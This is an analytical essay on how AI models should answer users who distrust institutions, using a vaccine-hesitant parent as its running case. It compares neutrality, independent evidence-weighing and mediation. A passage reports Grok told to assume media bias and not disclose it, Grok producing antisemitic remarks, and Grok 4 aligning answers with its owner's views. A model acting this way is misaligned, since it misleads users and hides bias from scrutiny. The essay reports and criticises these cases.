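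The August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists a clarification of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in questions from distrustful users. A parent might ask which vaccines to skip "now that the CDC admits they cause autism". An assistant that just lists vaccines has accepted a false premise, because even on its rewritten page, the agency claims only that studies have not ruled out a link. If the parent adds that their own clinic earns a bonus for every vaccinated child, that premise is unsupported, but the assistant can't tell from the conversation whether the clinic does. The assistant should correct the first claim. For the second, it can ask how the parent knows or explain how to find out.

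The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganized the rules around five values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is honesty, including about what the model is unsure of.

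Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to a passage quoted there, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may raise facts or consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, a weakness the flat-earth example also had.

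### Facts, moral questions and tastes

OpenAI's rules have never required the same neutrality on every subject. The October 2025 version divides questions into types and treats each type differently. The last column applies these types to the parent's case.

| Kind of question | What OpenAI asks of the model | The parent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support | Do vaccines cause autism? |
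| Moral or political | Describe laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance, except on fundamental human rights violations | Should schools require vaccination? |
| Personal taste | Chat, and respect the person's preference | Would we rather see a doctor or a nurse? |

Separating factual questions from value questions is sensible, because a company can report what forty studies found without taking a side on school rules. In *Inside our approach*, OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where success is objective, but can't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make. On this view, even a far more capable assistant would have no special authority over whether a family should accept a small risk for its neighbours' benefit.

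People who distrust institutions rarely separate these kinds of question. "Should I vaccinate my child?" includes a factual question about risks and a moral one about other people's children, and the parent may really be asking whether the agency lies. The tenant's claim that the court is corrupt can be factual, moral or both. The patient who wants to stop taking an antidepressant immediately raises a factual question about withdrawal and a personal one about whether dulled emotions matter more than the risk of relapse. An assistant that treats any of these questions as simply controversial, and stays neutral on every part of it, will fail to answer parts that it could have answered.

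To apply the rules, an assistant therefore has to separate the parts of the question and tell the user which one it is answering. This is hard because people also disagree about which parts are settled fact. The parent may think that the vaccine question is open and that calling it settled is political. The CDC's website has supported the parent's view since November 2025.

OpenAI's October 2025 text leaves a gap by telling models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", which are two different measures. When a president blames vaccines for autism, the claim may gain wide acceptance without gaining any evidence. Mowshowitz raised a similar concern about the 2024 draft, asking whether it let popular opinion determine attention and truth. Evidence should take priority on factual questions, and OpenAI's instruction to favour the strongest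 scientific support suggests that the company agrees.

### The US government's neutrality requirement

The US government has set a similar rule for the AI systems it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

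In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Agencies must also collect documents from the seller, such as its acceptable-use policy and a technical description of the model, and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. These documents can show what a developer intended, but they are weaker evidence of how the model will answer a particular question.

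The order doesn't govern what ChatGPT tells a parent at home, but developers who sell to both the government and the public may prefer to train one model that satisfies everyone. The order criticizes a model for telling a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes nearly the same question, and the only acceptable answer is "Yes", misgendering would be okay in that case.

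A government that demands neutrality has to decide what counts as a departure from it. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as its example of ideological dogma, and supporters of those programmes are unlikely to consider that choice neutral. The order's two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, can also conflict. Four months after the order, the CDC abandoned its statement that vaccines do not cause autism. A model in a federal office that reports what the studies found meets the "truth-seeking" requirement but contradicts the government that bought it, and an official who dislikes the answer could call it ideological. Any developer that promises neutrality, even voluntarily, faces the risk that someone in power will redefine it.

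### What false balance does to readers

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Journalists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it.

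In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how balanced coverage affects readers. They randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two each gave only one side, and the last was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided helped explain the lower certainty.

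If an editor always quotes one expert from each side, readers can't infer from the article how experts are divided, because it would be the same whether they split 50 to 50 or 97 to 3.

Quoting two opposing experts can distort readers' sense of the consensus even when they know how expert opinion is split. Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Everyone in the experiments saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts and were worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

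In *Including "Evidentiary Balance" in News Media Coverage of Vaccine Risk* (2015), Clarke, Dixon and colleagues studied articles that covered both sides of the dispute over whether vaccines cause autism but also made clear where the weight of the evidence lay. Their results suggest that such articles make readers more certain that vaccines are safe by correcting the impression that scientists are divided. Under some conditions, though, the effect depended on how much readers already deferred to science. An assistant therefore can't assume that a sentence about the weight of the evidence will work as well on users who distrust scientists, the ones who most need it.

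These experiments used news articles and short comments, not chatbots, whose users can ask follow-up questions. Still, the format OpenAI recommends for disputes over values looks much like the balanced articles. Its sample answers on dog adoption and taxes for the wealthy each give one side and then the other at about equal length. That format is reasonable for taxes, but if an assistant used it for vaccines and autism, these studies suggest that some parents would come away less sure of a well-established finding than before they asked.

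### Whether silence takes a side

Critics object that an assistant can't avoid influencing people by keeping quiet. Mowshowitz wrote in his review of the 2024 draft that, on some subjects, many people hear "I have no opinion" as a very strong opinion. OpenAI partly agrees, and its October 2025 rules call refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", on the ground that refusal implicitly endorses the status quo.

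The objection is sound, but silence favours whatever the user already believed or will hear next, which isn't always the status quo. A parent who believes that vaccines cause autism, and gets no answer, will probably leave with the same belief. The consequences aren't neutral either, because the child remains unvaccinated while the parent is undecided.

Defenders of neutrality reply that it applies to values, not facts. They think an assistant should tell the parent what the studies found and stay out of the argument over school rules. OpenAI's rules largely match this view. They also forbid lying by omission, which includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding, so a model that left out the studies to seem impartial would break the rules.

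This reply answers the objection in most cases, but it has a drawback. For many practical questions, the facts and one widely shared value are enough to decide what to do. Nearly every parent wants their child to avoid serious illness, and given that aim, the evidence favours vaccination for nearly every child. An assistant that states the facts but refuses to draw the conclusion is repeating the fentanyl reply. It can do better by saying that if the parent mainly wants the lowest risk of serious illness for the child, vaccinating is the better choice. The assistant is then open about basing its advice on the facts and on a value that the parent supplies and can reject.

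Uncertainty gives an assistant a better reason to hold back. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then no answer, with a confident wrong answer last. If a confident wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a confident right one does good, giving no answer is better than giving a confident one whenever the assistant is less than 90% sure. An assistant will often be less sure than that about new drugs or local courts, but it can be far surer that vaccines don't cause autism.

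The rule against persuasion is harder to assess. An assistant can state a finding, explain it when asked and keep to it under pressure without repeatedly trying to win the user over. That restraint protects people when the assistant is wrong. It also leaves some people with mistaken beliefs that more effort might have changed, and in the parent's case this puts a child at risk. A defender can answer that a company able to talk millions of people into vaccinating could use the same skill for worse ends, which is a good reason to be wary of training assistants to persuade.

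Staying neutral about values also doesn't give the assistant a way to find the facts. It still has to defer to some body of experts or judge the evidence itself, and the case for neutrality provides no basis for choosing between the two.

### What a neutral assistant would tell the parent

The assistant would first separate the question of autism from that of side effects. It would tell the parent plainly that the studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and if the parent brought up the CDC page, it would answer much as a deferring assistant would. It would add that vaccines do have side effects and that serious ones are rare.

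When a user asks whether schools should require vaccines, or how much a family owes its neighbours, a neutral assistant would give the main arguments on each side without endorsing one. It would offer to look at any specific accusation against a health agency, but would not defend the agency's honesty in general.

Suppose the parent then asks, "So should I do it?" A neutral assistant's best answer is that vaccination is the safer choice if the child's health is the main concern, and that the decision belongs to the parent. OpenAI's October 2025 rules include a sample reply that flips an imaginary coin when a user demands that the assistant pick a side in an unnamed debate, but that would be absurd here. To accept the conditional answer, the parent doesn't have to trust pediatricians or the CDC but does have to trust the studies. A parent who believes that drug companies paid for those studies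 will want to know why the assistant thinks they are sound.

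## The case for judging the evidence independently

A parent who thinks drug companies paid for the vaccine studies is questioning the quality of the evidence. Citing official endorsements or giving a balanced summary doesn't address that doubt. An assistant that judges independently would find out who paid and check whether the result holds in studies the companies had no part in. It would then tell the parent what it concludes and how sure it is, even if it disagreed with the health agency.

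### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic takes much of this position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its published account of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It also forbids "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or to placate someone. For example, if Claude thinks the CDC's autism page is wrong, it can't just say that opinions differ.

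A speaker is calibrated if about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence turn out to be true. This standard can help even when nobody yet knows the answer. In March 2020, the World Health Organization wrongly ruled out airborne spread of Covid-19. A calibrated assistant could have said that the question was open, without knowing that the WHO was wrong, because the evidence was too weak to settle it.

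However, in the same document, Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Like defenders of neutrality, they worry about one assistant nudging so many people towards its opinions. They add that Claude may still share its views and call some claims false.

These instructions are compatible if stating a view differs from campaigning for it. Claude can tell the parent that vaccines don't cause autism and explain why. It shouldn't keep returning to the subject after the parent has moved on, and it may not choose facts for their effect on the parent. Askell and colleagues count selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, so Claude couldn't hide the rare severe allergic reactions to keep a wavering parent willing to vaccinate. OpenAI's October 2025 rules lead to much the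 same answers on factual questions, but Anthropic is more explicit that an official body's position can conflict with the evidence.

Anthropic doesn't specify how good a reason Claude needs before it contradicts a health agency. It should probably be a strong one. Suppose an assistant and an agency are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree on about 180, and each will be right on about 90 of those. So even an assistant as reliable as the agency has no general reason to prefer its own answer, and one that contradicts medical bodies every week is probably making mistakes. To contradict the agency, an assistant needs a reason specific to the case, such as a study the agency ignored or a politician's order to the agency.

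### Checking a disputed claim

Suppose the parent writes that the CDC is corrupt, that drug companies paid for the safety studies and that vaccines cause autism. An independent assistant would first separate these claims, because each needs different evidence and one can be true when another is false. Vaccines don't cause autism, for example, even if drug companies paid for many of the studies.

Next the assistant would look for evidence that doesn't depend on the body the parent distrusts. For a parent who distrusts the CDC, this means research done in other countries with those countries' health records. The 40 studies of vaccines and autism come from seven countries.

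Evidence from people who would have liked the opposite result is especially useful. Kennedy is a longtime critic of vaccines, yet his research programme has stalled without finding evidence that they cause autism. A stalled programme is weaker evidence than a finished study that found no link. Still, anyone who thinks officials are hiding a link has to explain why Kennedy hasn't revealed it.

The third step is to examine the distrusted body's record and incentives on this particular question, including financial ones. *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper on how laypeople can choose between specialists, cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues' comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the analyses sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. Some of this gap may exist because companies pay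 for analyses of drugs they already expect to do well. Even so, a reader learns very little from a favourable conclusion in a company-sponsored analysis, because unfavourable ones are so rare.

When a parent distrusts vaccine makers, the assistant can set aside every study those companies paid for and check whether the remaining studies support the same conclusion. If they do, the parent and the assistant don't need to agree about how corrupt the companies are. If little evidence remains, as may happen with a new drug that only its manufacturer has tested, the parent's suspicion should make the assistant less confident in the conclusion.

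Last, the assistant gives a conclusion on each claim, says how confident it is, and explains what would change its mind. It can be nearly certain that vaccines don't cause autism, fairly sure that company money biases some drug research, and unable to say whether a particular clinic earns a bonus for each vaccinated child. A single verdict on whether the parent is "right" would hide these differences.

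### Goldman's five tests

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as at least partly blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because a person who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's. He listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose, and an assistant can also use all five to some extent.

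| Evidence | The layperson's difficulty | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Can't check the technical premises | Read the studies and see which objections each side has answered |
| Agreement from other experts | Can't tell separate judgement from copying | Trace whose data and funding each one used |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | Has to trust whoever awarded them | Look up qualifications and retractions, with the same need for trust |
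| Interests and biases | Can miss a bias that a whole field shares | Compare funding statements across many studies, but may miss the same bias |
| Past track record | Rarely has the records | Compare old predictions with what happened, if someone published both |

The first test gives an assistant its largest advantage. Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from an argument. The direct way is to check the premises and see that they support the conclusion, which laypeople usually can't do. The indirect way is to watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. As *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains, Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts because a layperson has little hope of settling the issue. An assistant that can read the forty studies can attempt both.

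Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. The warning applies even more to an AI assistant, which answers fluently whether it is right or wrong. A parent who judges it by how well it performs in conversation will tend to trust it too much.

Agreement helps only under a condition that Goldman states exactly. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' believing it. Once a listener knows that the first expert believes *H*, learning that the second does too should raise the listener's confidence only if

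$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)$$

The second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A disciple who repeats a guru's every opinion does not meet this condition. Neither does someone who follows the guru 40% of the time regardless of whether the guru is right.

Most real experts rely partly on one another's judgments and partly on their own. The listener who trusted the health agency began with a 0.80 belief that a treatment was safe. An independent verdict from a second agency raised that belief to about 0.97, while a copied verdict left it at 0.80. If the second agency copies the first agency's verdict half the time and otherwise makes its own assessment, the belief rises to 0.88. Checking how much the agencies copied is tedious for a parent, but an assistant could do much of that work in minutes.

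Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess sometimes become claims that anyone can check. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a parent can't check an epidemiologist's model of measles but can check whether outbreaks followed in places where vaccination fell. A single family can't check claims about the cause of autism this way, because one child's diagnosis doesn't show what caused it.

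This test is harder to apply to institutions, because the people behind the record may have left. The scientists who earned the CDC its reputation on vaccines didn't write its new autism page, so a parent can learn little about the page from their record.

### When distrust is warranted

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Researchers misled the men into thinking they were being treated and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. The CDC was running the study when press reports ended it.

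The philosopher Naomi Scheman uses Tuskegee to argue that people can be right to distrust scientists whose findings are correct. As Fellows (2017) summarises the argument in *Trust without Shared Belief*, laypeople can't be responsible for learning enough science to check its claims. They rely on institutions to police scientists, so they can reasonably judge scientists by their institution's record. If the institution has been "demonstrably unjust", marginalised people have good reason to distrust its members, even where the injustice didn't make the findings wrong. This extends Goldman's tests from individual experts to the organisations that employ or certify them.

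Scheman explains why a Black patient can distrust medical research without making a mistake in reasoning. Her argument doesn't show that the research is false, and she doesn't claim it does. In her abstract for a later talk, *The Epistemic Role of Trust Between Scientists and Lay Publics*, she describes people who might rationally mistrust "if not 'science,' then the various messengers" that deliver its findings. An assistant can use that distinction by agreeing that a messenger has behaved badly and then looking for the finding in another source.

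The philosopher Heidi Grasswick argues in *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms* (2018) that members of marginalised groups suffer an injustice when social conditions prevent them from forming a responsible trust in science. They miss out on knowledge that might help them. According to Fellows, Grasswick also holds that, beyond publishing their results, scientists must work out who stands to suffer significant harm and make sure those people receive the knowledge.

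*Pernicious Epistemically Justified Distrust and Public Health Skepticism* (Satta and Davidson, 2019) describes beliefs that are justified by other people's past misconduct but now hurt the person who holds them. Someone whose family learned from Tuskegee to avoid government doctors may have reasoned well and still miss a vaccine that would have protected them. An assistant that simply validates the distrust leaves this person at risk, even though it would be wrong to call their reasoning irrational.

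Maya Goldenberg applies similar ideas to vaccines in her book *Vaccine Hesitancy*. A review, *Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg* (2021), places her among philosophers who stress that scientific and health institutions have helped undermine trust in themselves. On this view, a hesitant parent may be responding to how institutions have behaved, which more facts about vaccines won't address. This fits the survey evidence that scientific literacy explains little of the difference in trust between countries. It fits less well with parents who rely mainly on an influencer who invents misconduct, so an assistant has to check whether the alleged misconduct happened.

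### What a bad record on one question implies about another

In a conference abstract, *Pluralizing the Relationships of Public Trust in Science*, Grasswick writes that trust and distrust tend to "travel" from one relationship between scientists and the public to others, and calls this a more serious concern than individual failures.

Whether distrust in one case should extend to another depends on whether the two share a cause. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an agency is captured, meaning that it would call 90% of unsafe treatments safe, and a 90% chance that it is honest and would call only 10% of them safe. Either way, it would call 95% of safe treatments safe. If the listener gave a treatment a 30% chance of being safe, the agency's endorsement raises that to 69%.

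Then the listener learns that the agency lied about something else. If a captured agency would have told that lie half the time and an honest one only 2% of the time, the chance that the agency is captured rises from 10% to about 74%. The same endorsement now raises the listener's belief from 0.30 to only 0.37, rather than 0.69, and the listener has reasoned correctly. If a separate office told the lie for reasons that don't affect drug safety, the endorsement should still raise the belief to 0.69.

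An assistant can ask whether the past abuse and the current claim involve the same people, incentives and lack of oversight. In Tuskegee, researchers deceived Black patients and let them come to harm. That history bears directly on whether a Black patient should trust a consent form, or an agency's claim that it looked for harms in Black patients and found none. It gives much less reason to doubt a result that Danish or Japanese researchers could have disproved with their own records.

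An agency that has lied before can still be right, since even one that says whatever is convenient will tell the truth when the truth is convenient. People often conclude instead that the opposite of what it says must be true. That follows only if the agency is more likely to call a treatment safe when it is unsafe than when it is safe, which is a much stronger charge than dishonesty.

Sometimes experts have been wrong about the very question the user is asking, and it matters in which direction they erred. British guidelines long described antidepressant withdrawal as usually mild and brief, until the Royal College of Psychiatrists acknowledged in 2019 that it can be severe and long-lasting for some people. A patient who wants to stop the drugs at once because psychiatrists played down their effects is partly justified in distrusting psychiatrists, but correcting for that error makes stopping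 at once look more dangerous.

### Learning from the institutions it judges

One objection is that an assistant isn't independent. Models learn medicine mostly from text that doctors, journals and health agencies published. If a model would repeat the medical consensus whether or not it was true, it fails Goldman's condition, and its agreement adds no evidence for the consensus. Asking more chatbots doesn't help much, since they learned from similar text.

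An assistant that only says "I looked into it and the doctors are right" should hardly move a parent who thinks the doctors are corrupt. The assistant has to give evidence that the parent can follow up, such as who ran a study, who paid for it and what it measured.

The objection applies less strongly to the assistant's ability to reason. Training text also includes critics' papers, lawsuits against drug companies and data from rival governments. A model can detect that a press release goes beyond the findings of the study behind it, or that two tables in a paper don't match, even if no institution has pointed this out.

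But an assistant cannot recover unpublished data by reasoning. If a company withheld its unfavourable trials, an assistant that reads every available paper will confidently reach the company's conclusion. Independent judgement therefore works best on old questions that many rival groups have studied, such as the autism question, and worst where one institution holds nearly all the evidence. That may be the case for a recently approved drug, and for the tenant's local court if nobody publishes its judges' decisions in a form that an assistant can search.

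### Judging an argument by its author

Models may also rate an argument differently depending on whose name is on it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered study with 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator. The models rated short policy arguments that Loi attributed to different organisations. Loi requested each rating separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence it.

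OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about AI and national security an average score of 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, and 0.36 when the identical text was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. It rated a civil-rights argument almost the same under both names, at 0.72 and 0.74. The model seems to have marked down an argument that didn't fit the group it was attributed to, since a general preference for Republicans would have raised the College Republicans' scores on both arguments. Loi considers this explanation supported but not proven, and two of the six systems, GPT-4o and the evaluator, showed only small effects of this kind.

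The models' written reasons were also inconsistent. In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on government debt when the argument was attributed to a Social Democrat, on the grounds that the position didn't fit her party. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to a fiscal conservative. Its stated reason was that the economic problems must be severe to change such a person's mind. Either inference could be sensible, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them.

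Loi tested policy arguments, so the size of the effect on medical evidence is unknown. If the effect carried over, an assistant might underrate a safety finding from Kennedy's department because it seemed out of character, even though that is what makes the finding valuable to a suspicious parent.

Loi describes two ways to govern this behaviour. Under the "Platonic" approach, a model follows a fixed standard of correct reasoning, judges an argument only on its logic and evidence, and by default ignores who made it. Under the "Liberal" approach, which has nothing to do with party politics, developers set procedures rather than privileging a single standard. A model may consider the source if it states its reasons openly, treats all sides alike and responds to challenges.

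Loi prefers the Liberal approach because much of what people bring to an assistant is testimony, which the assistant can't check directly and must weigh partly by who is speaking. When a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against the executive's interests. The inference fails if someone invented the quotation or if the executive had nothing to lose by the admission. Loi argues that a Platonic designer couldn't write rules for all such cases, because what speakers stand to lose varies too much between people and settings to list in advance.

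That argument is persuasive about testimony, but the Liberal approach has drawbacks. Loi accepts that two models following the same procedures may reach different verdicts. Such disagreement is tolerable in a debate about government debt but awkward for a parent who asks two assistants about the same vaccine. It also makes deliberate bias harder to detect, since a developer can always say that its model weighed the sources differently.

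Loi's most useful proposal, which doesn't require choosing either approach, is that a model should judge separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is and whether the source really said it. With a vaccine study, the assistant can check the design and the arithmetic without looking at the authors' names. It needs the names only to judge what it has to take on trust, such as whether the researchers reported all their results.

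### When the owner chooses whom to distrust

A company can change how its assistant treats whole classes of sources by editing a few lines of text. The clearest example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Like most chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives before the user's question. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in the spring of 2025 these instructions included a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Anthropic asks something similar of Claude.

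*xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that in early July 2025, after Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and added that it needn't repeat this to the user. The instruction covered only subjective viewpoints, and in the published prompt xAI also asked Grok to substantiate its politically incorrect claims. But Goldman's test of bias starts from evidence about a particular expert, whereas xAI told Grok to assume bias before it had seen the source, and allowed it to do so without telling the user.

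Within days Grok was praising Hitler and making antisemitic remarks. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* connects this behavior to the instruction to be politically incorrect, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the line on media bias. The article's account of the following days is more relevant. On 8 July Grok told a user that there are potentially infinite genders. On 11 July xAI instructed it to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, and Grok then called the same idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two. Its supposedly independent view had reversed, although nothing had been discovered about gender that week. On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt.

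The next model, Grok 4, had a different problem. When a user asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said to align itself with the company. xAI acknowledged this in a statement that the programmer Willison reproduced. The company then added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own independent analysis. An assistant that judges evidence independently only because of such an instruction will stop doing so when the company removes it.

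Owners can abuse deference and neutrality too, by choosing which authorities an assistant follows or which disputes it treats as open. The abuse is easier to catch in a deferring assistant, because anyone can compare its answer with what the authority published. Outsiders spotted the changes to Grok quickly because xAI posts its prompts publicly. If xAI had trained a similar bias into the model, it would have been much harder to find. An assistant that claims to judge for itself should therefore have to show which sources it used, which it discounted and why.

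### A reply about the studies

An assistant taking this position would first acknowledge that the parent is partly right, since drug companies do pay for research and their money can affect what researchers conclude. It would then offer to leave out every study a vaccine maker funded and everything the CDC has published, and look at the rest.

The rest includes large studies by independent researchers in several countries, which find no link between vaccines and autism. The assistant would name a few and say who paid for each, so that the parent could look them up or take them to someone they trust. It would mention that Kennedy's own programme has found no evidence of a link either. It would say that it is about as sure of this as of anything in medicine, but that several large, well-run studies finding more autism among vaccinated children would change its mind. It would also say that it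 is less sure about very rare side effects of the newest vaccines.

Then the assistant would recommend vaccinating the child, after asking about immune disorders and severe allergies. If the parent objected that the assistant had learned this from the medical establishment, it would agree that its own opinion shouldn't count as independent evidence, and go back to the studies.

Reviewing the evidence helps answer a parent who doubts it. Another parent might distrust doctors because a nurse once laughed at their question about a fever after a vaccination. A careful review of forty studies would not make that parent want to go back to the clinic.

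## The case for mediating between user and institution

The parent whom a nurse laughed at may accept the studies but doubt that anyone at the clinic will take their next question seriously. An assistant that mediates would address that doubt first, by helping the parent deal with the clinic or find another one, and would bring in the evidence when the parent wants it.

### What the work involves

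The assistant starts by asking what happened, since "I don't trust doctors" could come from a rude appointment, a relative's missed diagnosis or a video about drug companies. It then concedes whatever is true in the complaint. If a nurse laughed at a question about a very young baby's fever, for example, the assistant can say that the nurse behaved badly, because such a fever can need urgent treatment.

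Next, the assistant explains the institution's reasons, including the unflattering ones. Some clinicians open by saying that a child "is due for 2 shots today" instead of asking how the parent feels about vaccines. A parent may hear that as pressure. Clinicians do it partly because observational studies linked this opening to fewer objections from parents, as Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*. The parent may still dislike the habit, but now has an ordinary explanation to weigh against the sinister one.

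Last, the assistant offers options the parent can accept, such as seeing a different clinician at the same practice, getting a second opinion elsewhere, bringing a short list of questions to an appointment, or making a complaint, which the assistant can help write.

A human mediator normally hears from both sides, but an assistant hears only from the user and can't call the clinic to ask what the nurse remembers. It is more like a friend who coaches one party before a difficult meeting. It should treat the parent's story as probably true and probably incomplete.

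### Two ways of holding the conversation

Motivational interviewing began in the 1980s as a way to counsel people with drink and drug problems. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the person seems to mean, and draws out the person's own reasons for changing. Confronting or lecturing the person counts as a mistake.

*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step version for vaccines. The clinician first makes it safe for the patient to talk, then finds out what matters most to them. The clinician offers information only after these two steps, by asking permission, giving something that bears on the patient's worry, and asking what the patient makes of it. Finally, the clinician accepts that the patient will decide. The clinician would ask the parent "What worried you about the fever?" before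 saying how common fevers are. Throughout, the clinician listens for remarks that favour vaccination, such as "I'd hate her to catch measles", and encourages the patient to say more.

This leaves a gap when the patient believes something false. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* reports that clinicians have asked for training in how to respond to misinformation, which motivational interviewing doesn't cover. The empathetic refutational interview is meant to fill this gap. It assumes that a false belief often has an "attitude root", such as a fear, a moral conviction or a general suspicion of powerful people, and that attacking the root makes the person defensive.

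This method also has four steps. Suppose a parent says that drug companies exaggerate measles to sell vaccines. The clinician first asks open questions to find the root of the belief, which here is a suspicion of profit. Second, the clinician affirms that companies do profit from vaccines and that it is sensible to ask who gains. Third, the clinician refutes the claim in terms that fit the suspicion, for instance by explaining that public health systems pay for these vaccines and would save money by dropping one that did nothing. Finally, the clinician gives the facts about measles and the vaccine.

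The second method suits an honest assistant better, because a counsellor who never contradicts anyone may leave people believing something false about a child's safety.

### What happened when clinicians tried them

In 2024, Fasce and colleagues tested motivational interviewing and the refutational method with 30 family doctors in south-western Romania. Ten doctors had six hours of training in the first method, ten had six hours in the second, and ten had none. The doctors then talked with 334 hesitant patients, mostly about the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a virus that can cause cervical cancer.

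Patients' willingness to have the vaccine rose by 1.79 points with the refutational method, 1.26 with motivational interviewing and 0.43 with the untrained doctors. These raw figures overstate the training's effect, because the doctors had chosen their own groups and the refutational group's patients started out least willing, which left them the most room to rise. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between individual doctors, only the refutational group's patients were significantly more willing than the untrained doctors' patients. Neither method had a significant effect on general attitudes to vaccines.

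Patients whose doctors used motivational interviewing were 34% more likely to book an appointment, while the refutational group's 28% increase was not statistically significant. There was no significant difference in how satisfied patients were or whether they still had doubts.

Half of the untrained doctors' patients also booked, which is a lot for people who had been hesitant. Doctors in all three groups had given these conversations more time than usual, and one said that patients are used to being rushed and discouraged from asking questions. Time may matter as much as technique. An assistant has plenty of time, but its patience may mean less to a parent than a busy doctor's would, because the assistant gives up nothing by being patient.

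Some larger studies have also found benefits. In Quebec, motivational interviews with parents in a maternity ward raised the share of infants with up-to-date vaccines by 3.2 percentage points at three months and 7.3 at seven months, according to *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques*. A French randomised trial with 733 new mothers, *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, found that similar interviews lowered hesitancy by 5.8 points more than a leaflet did, on a 100-point scale.

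The trial closest to the parent's case was less encouraging. Opel and colleagues followed the children of 937 parents with negative attitudes to vaccines at 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. Clinicians at half the clinics learned to announce which vaccines were due and to switch to motivational interviewing if the parent resisted. Overall, their patients were no less behind on vaccines by 19 months than children at the other clinics. In Washington, 30% of children at the clinics with trained staff had every vaccine on time, compared with 17% at the others, but in Colorado the figures were 16% and 19%. The researchers decided to compare the states only after the trial, so the Washington result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

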